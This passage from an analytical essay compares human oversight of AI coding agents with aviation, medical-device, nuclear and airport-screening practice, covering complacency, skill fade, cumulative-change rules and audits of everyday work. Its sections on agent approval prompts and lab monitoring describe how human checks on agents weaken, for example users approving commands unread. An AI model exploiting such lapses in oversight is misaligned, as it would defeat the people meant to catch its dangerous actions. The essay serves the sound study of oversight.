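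Plans meet most of these conditions, but someone who approves a plan has not checked the actions that follow. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. If the agent departs from the plan, having reviewed the plan carefully offers little protection.

### Trust built on past success

Long before AI agents existed, Bainbridge described how hard it is to watch a machine that seldom fails. Drawing on experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can replace the person watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails, and operators will not monitor it well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve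 this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as they can click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

Another of Bainbridge's ironies is that people cannot check some automated decisions even when they pay attention. Companies often automate a decision because a computer can make it faster and take more into account. The operator then cannot confirm in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Developers now face a similar problem. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write.

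Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that seems to work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied it with 40 volunteers who steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system scanned for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, those whose system had constant reliability were much worse than the others at noticing its failures. When monitoring was the volunteers' only task, they did it well in both conditions.

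These results make complacency look more like a way of dividing attention than like laziness. People with several tasks shift their attention away from the one that seems to be running well without them. A developer who answers approval prompts while working on something else is in much the same position as the volunteers.

People can also feel in control while blocking less. Some of Yan's participants first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an action beyond its task, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% among participants who decided on every action. The two groups saw different requests, because the "never" rules had already blocked some. But the rule-writers also blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity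 overall, and their sense of control was not reliably lower.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited Bainbridge's argument three decades later. Technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained. This is to be expected, because greater reliability gives people fewer reasons to check and fewer chances to practise.

### Skills lost through disuse

A supervisor who pays full attention may still be unable to judge what the system is doing. Bainbridge warned that operators lose practice, and also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would have no chance to develop.

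Studies of airline pilots partly confirm this. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did.

Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found that 16 pilots tested in a Boeing 747 simulator had mostly kept their hand flying and instrument scanning skills, even when they rarely practised them. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Those whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. The two studies' findings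 differ on how well manual control lasts, but the loss of mental skills is the closer parallel for someone supervising an AI agent, who has to understand the work rather than perform it smoothly.

The best-known evidence involving AI comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They looked only at examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

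That is a large change in a short time, but the study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. The study also measured how well doctors did the task without the AI, not how well they noticed the AI's mistakes. No comparable study has measured whether developers become worse at judging dangerous commands after months of working with agents.

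Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. The most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero make a similar proposal for AI agents in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). People who handle only the unusual cases lose their skill, so an organisation should deliberately give them some tasks that an agent could do. Doing so gives up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

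### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues combine these problems into a broader argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who work through agents get less practice in the skills needed to oversee them, such as critical thinking and knowledge of the field. As agents improve, they also take on longer and more complicated work, so people are least prepared for the rare failures that most need a human response.

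Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that is plausible but has not been observed. If a developer trains an agent using its users' approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training produces more such summaries. Users then become less likely to read closely.

The slogan also overstates the evidence. The studies of pilots and doctors suggest that skills fade when people stop doing a task themselves, not that approving someone else's work damages judgement. A developer who supervises an agent in the morning and writes code in the afternoon might lose very little. Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that fit this narrower reading, including regular work without AI, breaks and rotation between tasks, and asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.

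One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives the user a result to evaluate, whereas an agent gives them an action to authorise in the middle of a plan. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people's habits to catch up.

Another reply is that experienced users are adapting by supervising differently. Anthropic concluded this after finding that they interrupt Claude more often. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, describes four kinds of supervision: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. A developer who approves a prompt without reading it may have already confined the agent to a sandbox or made a backup.

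The reply is right that unread prompts do not prove a lack of supervision, but it does not show that the newer methods catch dangerous actions. The 17 developers also used shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, but only 34% said they did so when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy more often approved many kinds of action without close review, and they did not report using more safeguards to compensate.

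## Rules that measure accumulated change against a fixed reference

People who approve a long run of small changes can get used to them, so some regulators decide in advance how much total change requires a new review. In aviation, the Changed Product Rule specifies how much of a modified aircraft must meet current safety requirements and when the manufacturer must apply for approval as if the aircraft were new.

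The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer that modifies the design can usually have the certificate amended instead of applying for a new one. The FAA proposed the original rule on such changes in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (1997), where it said it was seeing fewer completely new designs and more repeated changes to old ones.

### When a modified aircraft can keep older requirements

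The rule divides larger modifications into three classes:

| Class | Test | What must meet current requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Not significant | The aircraft keeps its general configuration, its principles of construction and the assumptions behind its approval | Nothing automatically, since the changed parts may follow older requirements |
| Significant | At least one of those no longer holds | The changed parts and the areas they affect, with exceptions |
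| Substantial | The change is so extensive that the FAA needs a "substantially complete investigation" | The whole aircraft, under a new type certificate |

The exceptions for significant changes apply where meeting a newer requirement would add little safety or be impractical. Areas the change does not affect keep their old requirements.

The test for a significant change already counts earlier changes. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024), a mainly industry group that advises the FAA, describes a manufacturer that raises an aircraft's maximum take-off weight by 9%, then updates the cockpit displays, then adds another 10% to the weight. If the structure has not been brought up to current requirements, the manufacturer has to count a 19% increase. Regulators have traditionally drawn the line at about 10%, so the manufacturer cannot stay under it by splitting the increase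 in two. The count restarts only when the manufacturer updates the requirements for the affected area.

Companies other than the manufacturer can also modify aircraft, under supplemental certificates. The rule treats two such modifications as one change if they depend on each other. If they are independent, the installer must check that they are compatible, but nobody has to assess them as one change.

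The test for a substantial change has a less certain starting point. The committee found existing policy "silent, confusing, or conflicting" about which version to use for comparison. Manufacturers compared each new version with the one they were modifying, so the reference moved with every change. Regulators later said that the reference was meant to stay fixed at the original design, or at a later version that had gone through a complete investigation.

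### Why the 737 MAX did not need a new certificate

The Boeing 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing applied for approval of the MAX in June 2012, and in March 2017 the FAA issued an amended certificate based on that of the previous 737 generation. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the aircraft's design requirements ranged in date from 1967 to 2012. Boeing also chose to meet a few requirements newer than its application.

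FAA guidance reserved "substantial" for drastic redesigns, such as moving the engines from the wings to the body, replacing a high wing with a low one, or switching from all-metal to all-composite construction. The MAX had larger engines, new winglets, a reshaped rear body, electronically controlled spoilers (panels on the wings) and MCAS. But it was still a low-wing metal aircraft with two jet engines under the wings.

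The comparison with the previous generation also left out most of the growth since 1967. The rule did not require Boeing to reassess unaffected areas, so no step in the process required an analysis of how everything on the aircraft worked together. The reviewers who criticised the rule's handling of cumulative effects still found that it had worked for "discrete changes".

There is little evidence that the substantial-change test led to many applications for new certificates before the MAX either. The committee found that manufacturers making a drastic redesign normally applied for a new certificate without analysing whether the rule required one, and that in other cases they sometimes failed to consider the test at all.

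### From the 2019 review to a "reference type design"

In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that regulators evaluate every change "from an integrated whole aircraft system perspective", with the flight and maintenance crews counted as part of that system. It also recommended criteria for recognising when an old design could no longer support the safety improvements in newer rules. The manufacturer would then have to change the design or apply for a new certificate.

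In section 117 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress required the FAA to improve the rule and to form an international team to work on it. The FAA also had to consider two stricter measures: ending amendments to a type certificate after a fixed period, and refusing amended certificates for aircraft with certain features, such as a new or revised flight control system.

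The team included regulators from the United States, the European Union, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan, and published its conclusions as the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022). The research organisation MITRE had studied the time limit for the FAA and advised against it after weighing its costs and benefits. MITRE suggested identifying the most safety-critical standards and deciding how far manufacturers could negotiate exceptions to each one. The regulators reached a similar view. A time limit would also be a poor measure of accumulated change, because it would apply equally to an aircraft that had barely changed in 40 years and one whose thrust had doubled.

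Instead, the regulators proposed that every modified aircraft be compared with a "reference type design", normally the version that received the original certificate. A later version could become the reference only if the whole aircraft met all the requirements in force when the manufacturer applied, without exceptions.

### Three characteristics out of five

A fixed reference helps little unless people agree on how much change is too much. In its December 2024 report, the committee proposed counting accumulated change in a transport aircraft, the category that includes airliners, as substantial when it affects at least three of five characteristics. The table applies this test to two entries from the report's appendix, both of which were originally treated as not substantial.

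| Characteristic | Affected if | Entry 6 | Entry 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main configuration or construction | For example, the wing or engines move, or composites replace metal throughout | No | No |
| Airframe | Any one of several limits is passed, including 40% in fuselage length, 20% in circumference, 30% in wing or tail area, or 5° in wing sweep | Yes: wing area up 37% | Yes: length up 41%, wing area up 40% |
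| Systems | Accumulated changes extensively alter the overall architecture, or critical parts of how the crew and aircraft interact | Yes: integrated digital systems replaced separate electromechanical instruments | No: the changes were "evolutionary" |
| Engines | They work on a different principle | No | No |
| Thrust or weight | Either changes by more than 45% | Yes: thrust up 91.5%, weight up 88.9% | Yes: thrust up 109%, weight up 66% |
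| Result | Three or more are affected | Three: substantial | Two: not substantial |

In entry 6, the fuselage became 13% wider and the aircraft 19% longer, both well within the limits, but the larger wing was enough to count the airframe as affected. The new systems and the extra thrust and weight brought the number of affected characteristics to three, and the committee notes that its test would require a new certificate for the aircraft.

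The committee does not name the aircraft in its appendix, but entry 32 is probably the 737 MAX compared with the original 737. The thrust and weight figures fit, and the entry lists electronically controlled spoilers among the changes. If so, the aircraft that prompted the reform would not need a new certificate even when compared with the 1960s version.

That result depends on a judgement about systems. Entry 32 had gained a digital autopilot, an autothrottle, electronic displays, digital engine controls and new flight control functions. The committee did not consider these additions an extensive change to the aircraft's architecture or to how the crew used it. A reviewer who disagreed would count three characteristics and require a new certificate. The numerical limits make the test look more objective than it is, because the part most relevant to automation has no numerical limit.

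The test is also a weak measure of human oversight. Reducing the number of pilots would not change even the systems characteristic if the necessary systems had already been developed and certified. Boeing's decision to let MCAS move the stabiliser four times as far would not have changed any measurement in the table.

The committee rejected a single limit because one low enough to catch every important redesign would also catch aircraft whose existing safety evidence was mostly still valid. Airbus increased the thrust and weight of its single-aisle airliners by about 30% and changed the airframe and systems only by lengthening the fuselage. Cessna increased the thrust and weight of one business jet by up to 87% and made its fuselage and wingspan about 20% longer. Neither project led to a substantially complete investigation.

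Of the 37 entries for transport aircraft in the "not substantial" list, three meet the new test, two of them nearly identical. This is some evidence that the test could catch accumulated change that current practice misses. But the committee chose its limits partly by looking at how much new investigation the same projects had needed. For example, it set the limit on fuselage circumference at 20% after noting that a 16% increase had caused little extra work. Limits fitted to past decisions will mostly agree with those decisions, even if some of the decisions were too lenient.

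### Industry's case against a fixed reference

The committee opposed a separate reference type design, although it drafted its proposals assuming that regulators would introduce one. It argued that a fixed reference would discourage improvement. A manufacturer close to the limit might abandon a useful change rather than pay for a new certificate, which would also require the aircraft to meet current standards for noise, emissions and fuel efficiency. Some aircraft have already exceeded the proposed limits, so even a modest update could require a complete investigation.

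This objection is serious because an old aircraft that nobody updates does not become safer. But it applies more to safety fixes than to heavier aircraft with more powerful engines, and the committee proposed exceptions for both. Manufacturers would not need a new certificate to correct an unsafe condition, meet environmental rules or build special versions such as firefighting aircraft. They would have five years to submit applications before the new test applied. For aircraft near or beyond the limits, each measured characteristic could also increase by up to another 10%.

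The proposed list ends with "Other changes found to be acceptable to the FAA". That would let the agency handle cases nobody foresaw, but could also let it waive the test whenever a manufacturer found the test inconvenient.

The committee's main alternative was to let manufacturers establish a new reference. If a company modified an aircraft several times and then put the latest version through an investigation of the whole design, that version would become the reference for later ones, even if they differed from the original by more than the limit. An aircraft family with several branches could have several references.

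It is sensible to let companies earn a newer reference version by completing a full review. An old version is useful for comparison because someone reviewed all of it, and a newer version that has been fully reviewed serves the same purpose. This also gives companies a reason to carry out full reviews before a rule forces them to.

The regulators and the committee disagreed about what a full review must include. The regulators would allow no exceptions to the requirements. In 2024 the committee wanted to accept some older requirements if the design still met the safety objectives of the newer ones. It also wanted a way for existing aircraft beyond the limits to become references, though it acknowledged that this would need more work to justify. If such an aircraft became a reference without a full review, the new rule would reset its accumulated change to zero instead of measuring it.

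### The July 2026 compromise

*Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026) moves closer to the regulators' position on this point. An aircraft could become a reference only if all of it met the requirements as they stood on a single date, with no reverting to older versions for particular areas. The FAA could still grant exemptions or accept an equivalent level of safety, as it can for a new aircraft.

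In return, the date would stay fixed if the project ran late. In one of the committee's examples, a manufacturer applies in February 2023 and expects approval by the end of 2027. Delays push approval back to 2029, so the changed parts must meet the requirements of February 2025, but the version can still become a reference under the 2023 requirements. The concession seems reasonable, since two years matter much less than the decades between the first 737 and the MAX.

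Other changes in the addendum would make a new certificate less likely:

- In 2024 the committee proposed comparing every "major" change with the reference. It now proposes this only for changes already classed as significant. A long series of smaller changes might never reach the comparison, although earlier changes still count when deciding what is significant.
- Current guidance calls for a substantially complete investigation when "most" of the existing safety evidence no longer applies. The committee would change this to "nearly all".
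- Later amendments to the safety requirements would no longer influence whether a change is significant. The FAA would look only at how the aircraft had changed, and not at how far its old requirements had fallen behind.

The second item could conflict with the five-characteristic test. A manufacturer whose aircraft met three of the characteristics could argue that much of its old evidence was still usable, and the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee does not explain which test would prevail.

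Of the 23 voting members, 16 agreed with the addendum as written, six agreed with comments, and one did not vote. The voters included Boeing, Airbus and other companies that the rule would bind. Their agreement suggests that manufacturers could accept the proposal, but it is not evidence that the limits are set correctly.

The FAA does not appear to have proposed a revised rule as of early December 2026. It had aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025, according to Aviation Daily's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*. The July addendum still discusses what should happen "if the FAA proceeds". The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026) limited the committee to giving advice and set its term to end on 15 July.

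In June 2026 the FAA proposed modernising the certification standards for transport aircraft and their engines, partly to reduce exemptions and special conditions. The proposal concerns the content of those standards, whereas the Changed Product Rule governs when a modified aircraft must meet them.

### Medical devices: counting changes since the last clearance

Many medical devices reach the US market because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The maker can modify its device without asking the FDA again, unless a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness or would make a major change to the device's intended use. Under FDA guidance, makers should compare the modified device with the version the agency most recently cleared and consider all the changes since then together.

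Measuring accumulated change against a fixed reference prevents a maker from assessing ten small modifications separately. But the FDA grants each new clearance by comparing the device with an earlier one, and that clearance creates a new reference. The ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant that DePuy recalled in 2010, descended from dozens of earlier devices spanning more than five decades.

The FDA has caught some changes that makers wrongly decided not to submit, though not always in time. In 2010, Olympus began selling a duodenoscope, a flexible instrument for examining the small intestine, with a newly sealed channel. It did not get a new clearance, which the FDA later said it needed. By the time the agency cleared a modified version in January 2016, hospitals had linked the instrument to outbreaks of drug-resistant infections. This was one design change rather than an accumulation, but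 it shows the weakness of letting the maker decide when the threshold has been reached.

Since 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve a plan for future changes. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what effect they could have. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan. In its guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks the maker to compare each planned change with the original device and to assess the combined effect of all the changes. The FDA can then review the combined effect before any of the changes are made, while it can still refuse the plan. These plans are too recent for there to be much evidence on whether they prevent harmful combinations of changes.

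### Nuclear plants: the "minimal increase" test

The operator of a US nuclear plant can change it without a licence amendment if the change passes eight tests in a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule known as 50.59. For example, the change must not cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident that the plant's safety analysis covers. The operator evaluates each change itself and sends the NRC a summary of such changes at least every two years.

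The reference is the plant's safety analysis report "as updated". Operators regularly revise this report to include their changes, so the reference moves with the plant. For example, under industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, an increase in the calculated radiation dose from an accident generally counts as minimal if it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. Ten such increases could use up about 65% of the original gap. However, the guidance also sets a fixed ceiling for each type of accident, so the total cannot keep growing unnoticed.

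Operators do apply to the NRC for amendments when a change fails one of the rule's tests. The rule's best-known failure involved the San Onofre plant in California, which replaced its steam generators with a different design. The operator concluded under 50.59 that most of the redesign needed no prior approval. In January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked after less than a year of operation, and the plant never restarted. The NRC's inspector general later found that agency inspectors missed a chance in 2009 to identify weaknesses in the operator's evaluation.

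### Chemical plants and oil platforms: looking for creeping change

Engineers in the process industries use the term "creeping change" for gradual changes that formal reviews tend to miss, such as ageing equipment, growing maintenance backlogs or the loss of experienced staff. Many of these happen without anyone deciding to change anything, so a rule that applies only when someone proposes a modification cannot catch them.

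One remedy is to examine the whole plant at regular intervals. US rules for hazardous chemical processes require companies to review most changes individually and to update the hazard analysis of the entire process at least every five years. British offshore operators must thoroughly review their safety cases on a similar schedule. A safety case is a written, evidence-based argument that an installation is safe enough for its stated use. Some operators also hold workshops to look for creeping change.

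A periodic review can find a danger that the review of a single change missed, as happened at a chemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana. In 2001 the plant's owner, Williams, added valves to two heat exchangers so that one could stay on standby while the other ran. Closing the valves could cut the standby unit off from its protection against excess pressure, but the review of that change did not identify the danger. In 2006 a hazard analysis of the wider process identified it and recommended keeping valves locked open on both units. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, the company secured them on the running unit but left the standby unit isolated. In 2013 the standby unit ruptured, and the explosion and fire killed two workers.

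## Observing normal operations: audits, reports and planted tests

The way people use a system also changes in small steps. Nobody files a change request when pilots gradually stop flying by hand, or when users begin to approve permission prompts without reading them. The product and the written procedures stay the same, so a reviewer who compares them with a fixed reference finds no difference. To detect this drift, an organisation has to observe how people work on ordinary days.

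Most other checks are poor at observing normal operations. An error budget counts failures, but most shortcuts don't cause any. An annual self-assessment, like those at trading firms, compares systems with rules. Simulator sessions show what pilots can do, but pilots in a simulator have no schedule to keep and tend to follow procedures closely, according to *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency.

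Unstable approaches show how a shortcut can become normal. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high as it nears the runway, and airlines generally tell crews to abandon the landing and try again. In observers' records of ordinary flights, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that crews did this in only 3% of unstable approaches. Another 87% ended in landings within all limits, and 10% in safe landings that exceeded some limit, such as touching down slightly long. Of the crews that abandoned the landing, 98% exceeded a limit while doing so. Crews therefore learned that continuing usually worked and that following the rule often meant exceeding a limit. Neither choice led to an accident that would have been investigated.

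Aviation uses several methods to collect evidence of this kind:

| Method | What goes in | Who judges it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit observation | An observer's notes on a scheduled flight | Airline and union representatives, who check the recorded errors against the airline's manuals | The airline chooses problems to fix and can repeat the audit |
| Flight-data monitoring | Recordings of what the aircraft did | Software that flags flights outside set limits, and analysts who look for trends | New guidance or training |
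| Confidential reporting | An employee's written account | A committee from the airline, the regulator and the union | Corrective action instead of punishment |
| Threat image projection | Screeners' responses to fake threats in X-ray images | A computer, which records a hit or a miss | Extra training for screeners who score too low |

### Observers in the cockpit

In a line operations safety audit, or LOSA, a trained observer sits in the cockpit's spare seat. The observer records threats such as bad weather, as well as each error the crew makes and whether the crew catches it. ICAO's categories separate deliberate breaches of procedure from slips and gaps in skill. If many crews deliberately skip the same step, practice has moved away from the written rule.

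Line operations safety audits began at Delta Air Lines in 1994, when managers wanted to know whether pilots used their teamwork training on ordinary flights. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), who helped develop the method, describe its history in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*. Their best example of a correction comes from Continental Airlines, which trained all its pilots in managing errors and made other changes across the company after an audit in 1996. A second audit in 2000 found 70% fewer approaches that failed the airline's stability criteria, and better use of checklists.

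That is a large improvement, but the figure comes from the airline's own manager of human factors training, and there was no comparison group. The case shows that an audit can find a bad habit and measure its correction. However, the 1996 audit was Continental's first of this kind, so it could not show whether or when unstable approaches had become more common.

Small samples make slow drift harder to detect. ICAO suggests observing about 50 randomly chosen crews in a large fleet, and treats samples of fewer than 25 as case studies. If five of 50 crews skip a check, the 95% confidence interval for the fleet-wide rate is about 3% to 22%. Two audits of that size could easily miss a rise from 10% to 15% between them.

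Pilots may also fly more carefully with an observer behind them. Klinect and colleagues worry that pilots who distrust the audit will "fake good performance", so they insist that observers record no names, dates or flight numbers and that any crew can refuse to take part. Managers and the pilots' association must also sign an agreement that nobody will use the results for discipline. If many crews refuse, the airline should suspend the audit. ICAO reported that none of more than 6,000 observations had led to a pilot being disciplined.

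These protections probably reduce the problem without removing it. If pilots trust a second audit less than the first, they may hide more, and the airline will see an improvement that did not happen. An airline can check for this by comparing the rate of unstable approaches in the audit with the rate in its flight recordings, which also cover unobserved flights.

By 2013 the organisation that runs most of these audits had collected more than 20,000 observations at over 70 airlines, according to Werfelman (2013). These counts show that the audits were widely adopted, but they don't measure how often airlines fixed the problems they found. In the same data, crews that knowingly broke a procedure were two to three times as likely to make other errors or mishandle a threat. Breaking a procedure may make other errors more likely, or careless crews may be more prone to both.

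### Flight data and the decline of hand flying

The clearest official warning about gradual loss of practice was the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (January 2013), an alert to airlines. It reported that an analysis of accidents, incidents and normal flights had found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low, and to include manual flying in training.

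The FAA did not name the analysis, but it was probably the PARC/CAST group's, which used the same kinds of data and appeared eight months later. The group was more cautious than the FAA, writing that the situation "may be escalating". It reported that almost everyone it interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual skills, but few could offer direct evidence because airlines do not usually collect data on those skills.

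It is also unclear whether the warning changed anything. Three years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had not determined whether airlines had increased manual flying. The auditors wrote that the agency was "not well positioned to determine" how often pilots flew by hand (quoted in Aviation Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements*, 2016). The FAA estimated that pilots used automation for 90% of flight time. In a later alert, it advised airlines not to set quotas for manual flying without scientific evidence for them.

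Flight recorders can show how much pilots fly by hand. Many airlines already analyse recordings from routine flights, and under the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) they can voluntarily share anonymous data so that the agency can follow national trends. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from an aviation safety group for the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average. A single measurement cannot show a decline, but an airline that had measured this every year since the 1990s would know how much practice its pilots had lost.

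In a programme that repeatedly measured corporate jet flights, the share with unstable approach events fell from 12.8% in 2006 to 4.5% in 2009, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The programme grew over those years, so some of the fall may have come from new members who already flew more carefully, rather than from the measurement. The programme later worked with the Foundation on safe landing guidelines for its members and used flight data to check whether members followed them.

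Recordings can show that an aircraft was too fast but not what the crew was thinking, so ICAO considers pilots' own reports necessary to explain them. Monitoring can also make the original problem worse by discouraging pilots from practising manual flying, since a pilot flying by hand is more likely to exceed the limits that software flags. RASG-PA urges pilots not to let fear of this stop them from practising. It asks airlines to accept more variation from crews who are practising and to make clear that manual flying will not lead to punishment.

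### Confidential reports and what they leave out

Employees will not report their own mistakes if doing so can get them fired. Under the US Aviation Safety Action Program, an airline, its employees' union and the FAA set up a joint committee to review voluntary reports. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the committee looks for the safety problem even if the employee or the airline broke a federal rule, and responds with corrective action instead of discipline.

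Reports can reveal problems that build up as an organisation adds new procedures. The PARC/CAST group described how airports kept adding new kinds of flight procedure without withdrawing the old ones. Voluntary reports described air traffic controllers who had little training in a newer type of fuel-saving descent. Each facility had to develop its own training and often learned what its controllers needed only after the procedure had caused numerous problems. The group recommended teaching air traffic staff more about how aircraft systems work.

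This was only a recommendation, and the correction had not been completed. The group also said the growth of safety data since 1996 had brought substantial benefits, but it did not separate the effect of reports from that of audits and flight recordings. Its account is therefore good evidence that airlines adopted confidential reporting, but not that reporting alone reversed a particular drift.

Reports also undercount the habits that matter most here. ICAO points out that once everyone in a group uses a shortcut, nobody sees it as something to report. Even employees willing to report problems may not recognise poor equipment or management as one if they have never worked with anything better. A developer who approves a command without reading it has no incident to report if the command is harmless.

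The PARC/CAST group's evidence fits this pattern. The group used voluntary incident reports to support its finding that pilots sometimes rely too much on automation, but not its finding about weak manual flying skills. Skills fade gradually, so there is no single event for a pilot to report, as there is when an autopilot does something unexpected. The number of reports is also hard to interpret, because an increase can mean more danger or more trust in the reporting system.

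### Fake threats in real luggage

Anthropic's experiment with testers planted one dangerous command per session in an artificial task, but airports plant threats in real work every day. With threat image projection, a computer inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if something looks suspicious, and the system immediately reveals whether the threat was fake. This measures screeners' performance and also shows them threats more often, which should help them stay alert.

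Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. The computer inserted a threat image into 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of those items. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, so the scores predict real performance. But they also overstate it, because screeners detected a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items.

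A score must also be based on enough test images to be reliable. Its reliability is the share of the variation in scores between screeners that reflects real differences rather than chance. If a score has reliability r, a score based on k times as many images has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). In the first half-year, 93 images gave a reliability of 0.7. Researchers recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone's job, and reaching that took about 1.7 times as many images, or 159.

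By the last half-year it took 324 images, and 82% of screeners had not seen that many. The average score had risen over the four years, so good and very good screeners differed less. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. Recognition is plausible because a screener who worked all four years would have seen roughly 2,700 projections, and the two image libraries held only about 500 different items at a time, each from four angles. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year. The researchers advise replacing the easiest ones faster once the average score approaches 90%.

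This makes it hard to keep a fixed reference. Screeners memorise the images if the airport never changes them, but changing them may mean that this year's score isn't comparable with last year's. Regular covert tests with real items can help show whether a higher score comes from better screening or an easier test.

Some fake threats are also recognisable at first sight. Buser and colleagues cite earlier work in which screeners judged about a third of the images at one airport to be unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. The scores at the European airport also counted only hits and misses, not false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would have scored 100%.

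Projected threats have revealed a gradual decline in screeners' detection within a single shift. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. The documented corrections target individuals. European rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and many must pass a test before they return to work. Buser and colleagues report no case of an airport using the scores to find a general decline and then changing how everyone worked.

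### Who can act on the findings

The European training threshold is unusual because it fixes the consequence of a bad result in advance. Cockpit audits have no equivalent. Under the FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), they are voluntary, and an airline does not have to show the agency its results. Klinect and colleagues compare an audit to a cholesterol test, after which the patient may decide to change nothing. ICAO even advises leaving recommendations out of audit reports so that people can first agree on the facts. This makes sense only if someone is then responsible for deciding what to do.

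That person also needs the authority to fix the cause. An airline whose audit finds that pilots confuse two descent modes can change its training, but only the manufacturer can remove a mode. Even the PARC/CAST group, with members from Boeing and Airbus, could only recommend such a change. If the people who receive a finding can change only training, they will probably respond with more training, even when reversing a feature would be better.

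## How AI labs could track the autonomy of their agents

An AI lab is better placed than an airline to act on what it learns about everyday use, because it controls the product as well as the data. If users approve commands without reading them, the lab can change the prompts, the default or the agent's permissions. Labs already measure several parts of an agent's autonomy, but they designed most of their reviews to assess how capable a model is rather than how much freedom a product gives it.

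### What labs measure now

Anthropic's February 2026 study covered Claude Code and agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, and had Claude classify them. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

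The 73% is an upper bound on the share of calls with human involvement. When Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right that a call involved nobody, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. About 8,000 calls in the sample were irreversible and roughly 270,000 had no apparent human involvement, but the totals don't show how many were both, which matters most for oversight. The overlap could include anywhere from none to all of the irreversible calls.

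People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The overall share could therefore fall because customers took on harder work, even if no settings changed. To detect a loss of oversight, a lab has to compare human involvement in similarly complex tasks over time.

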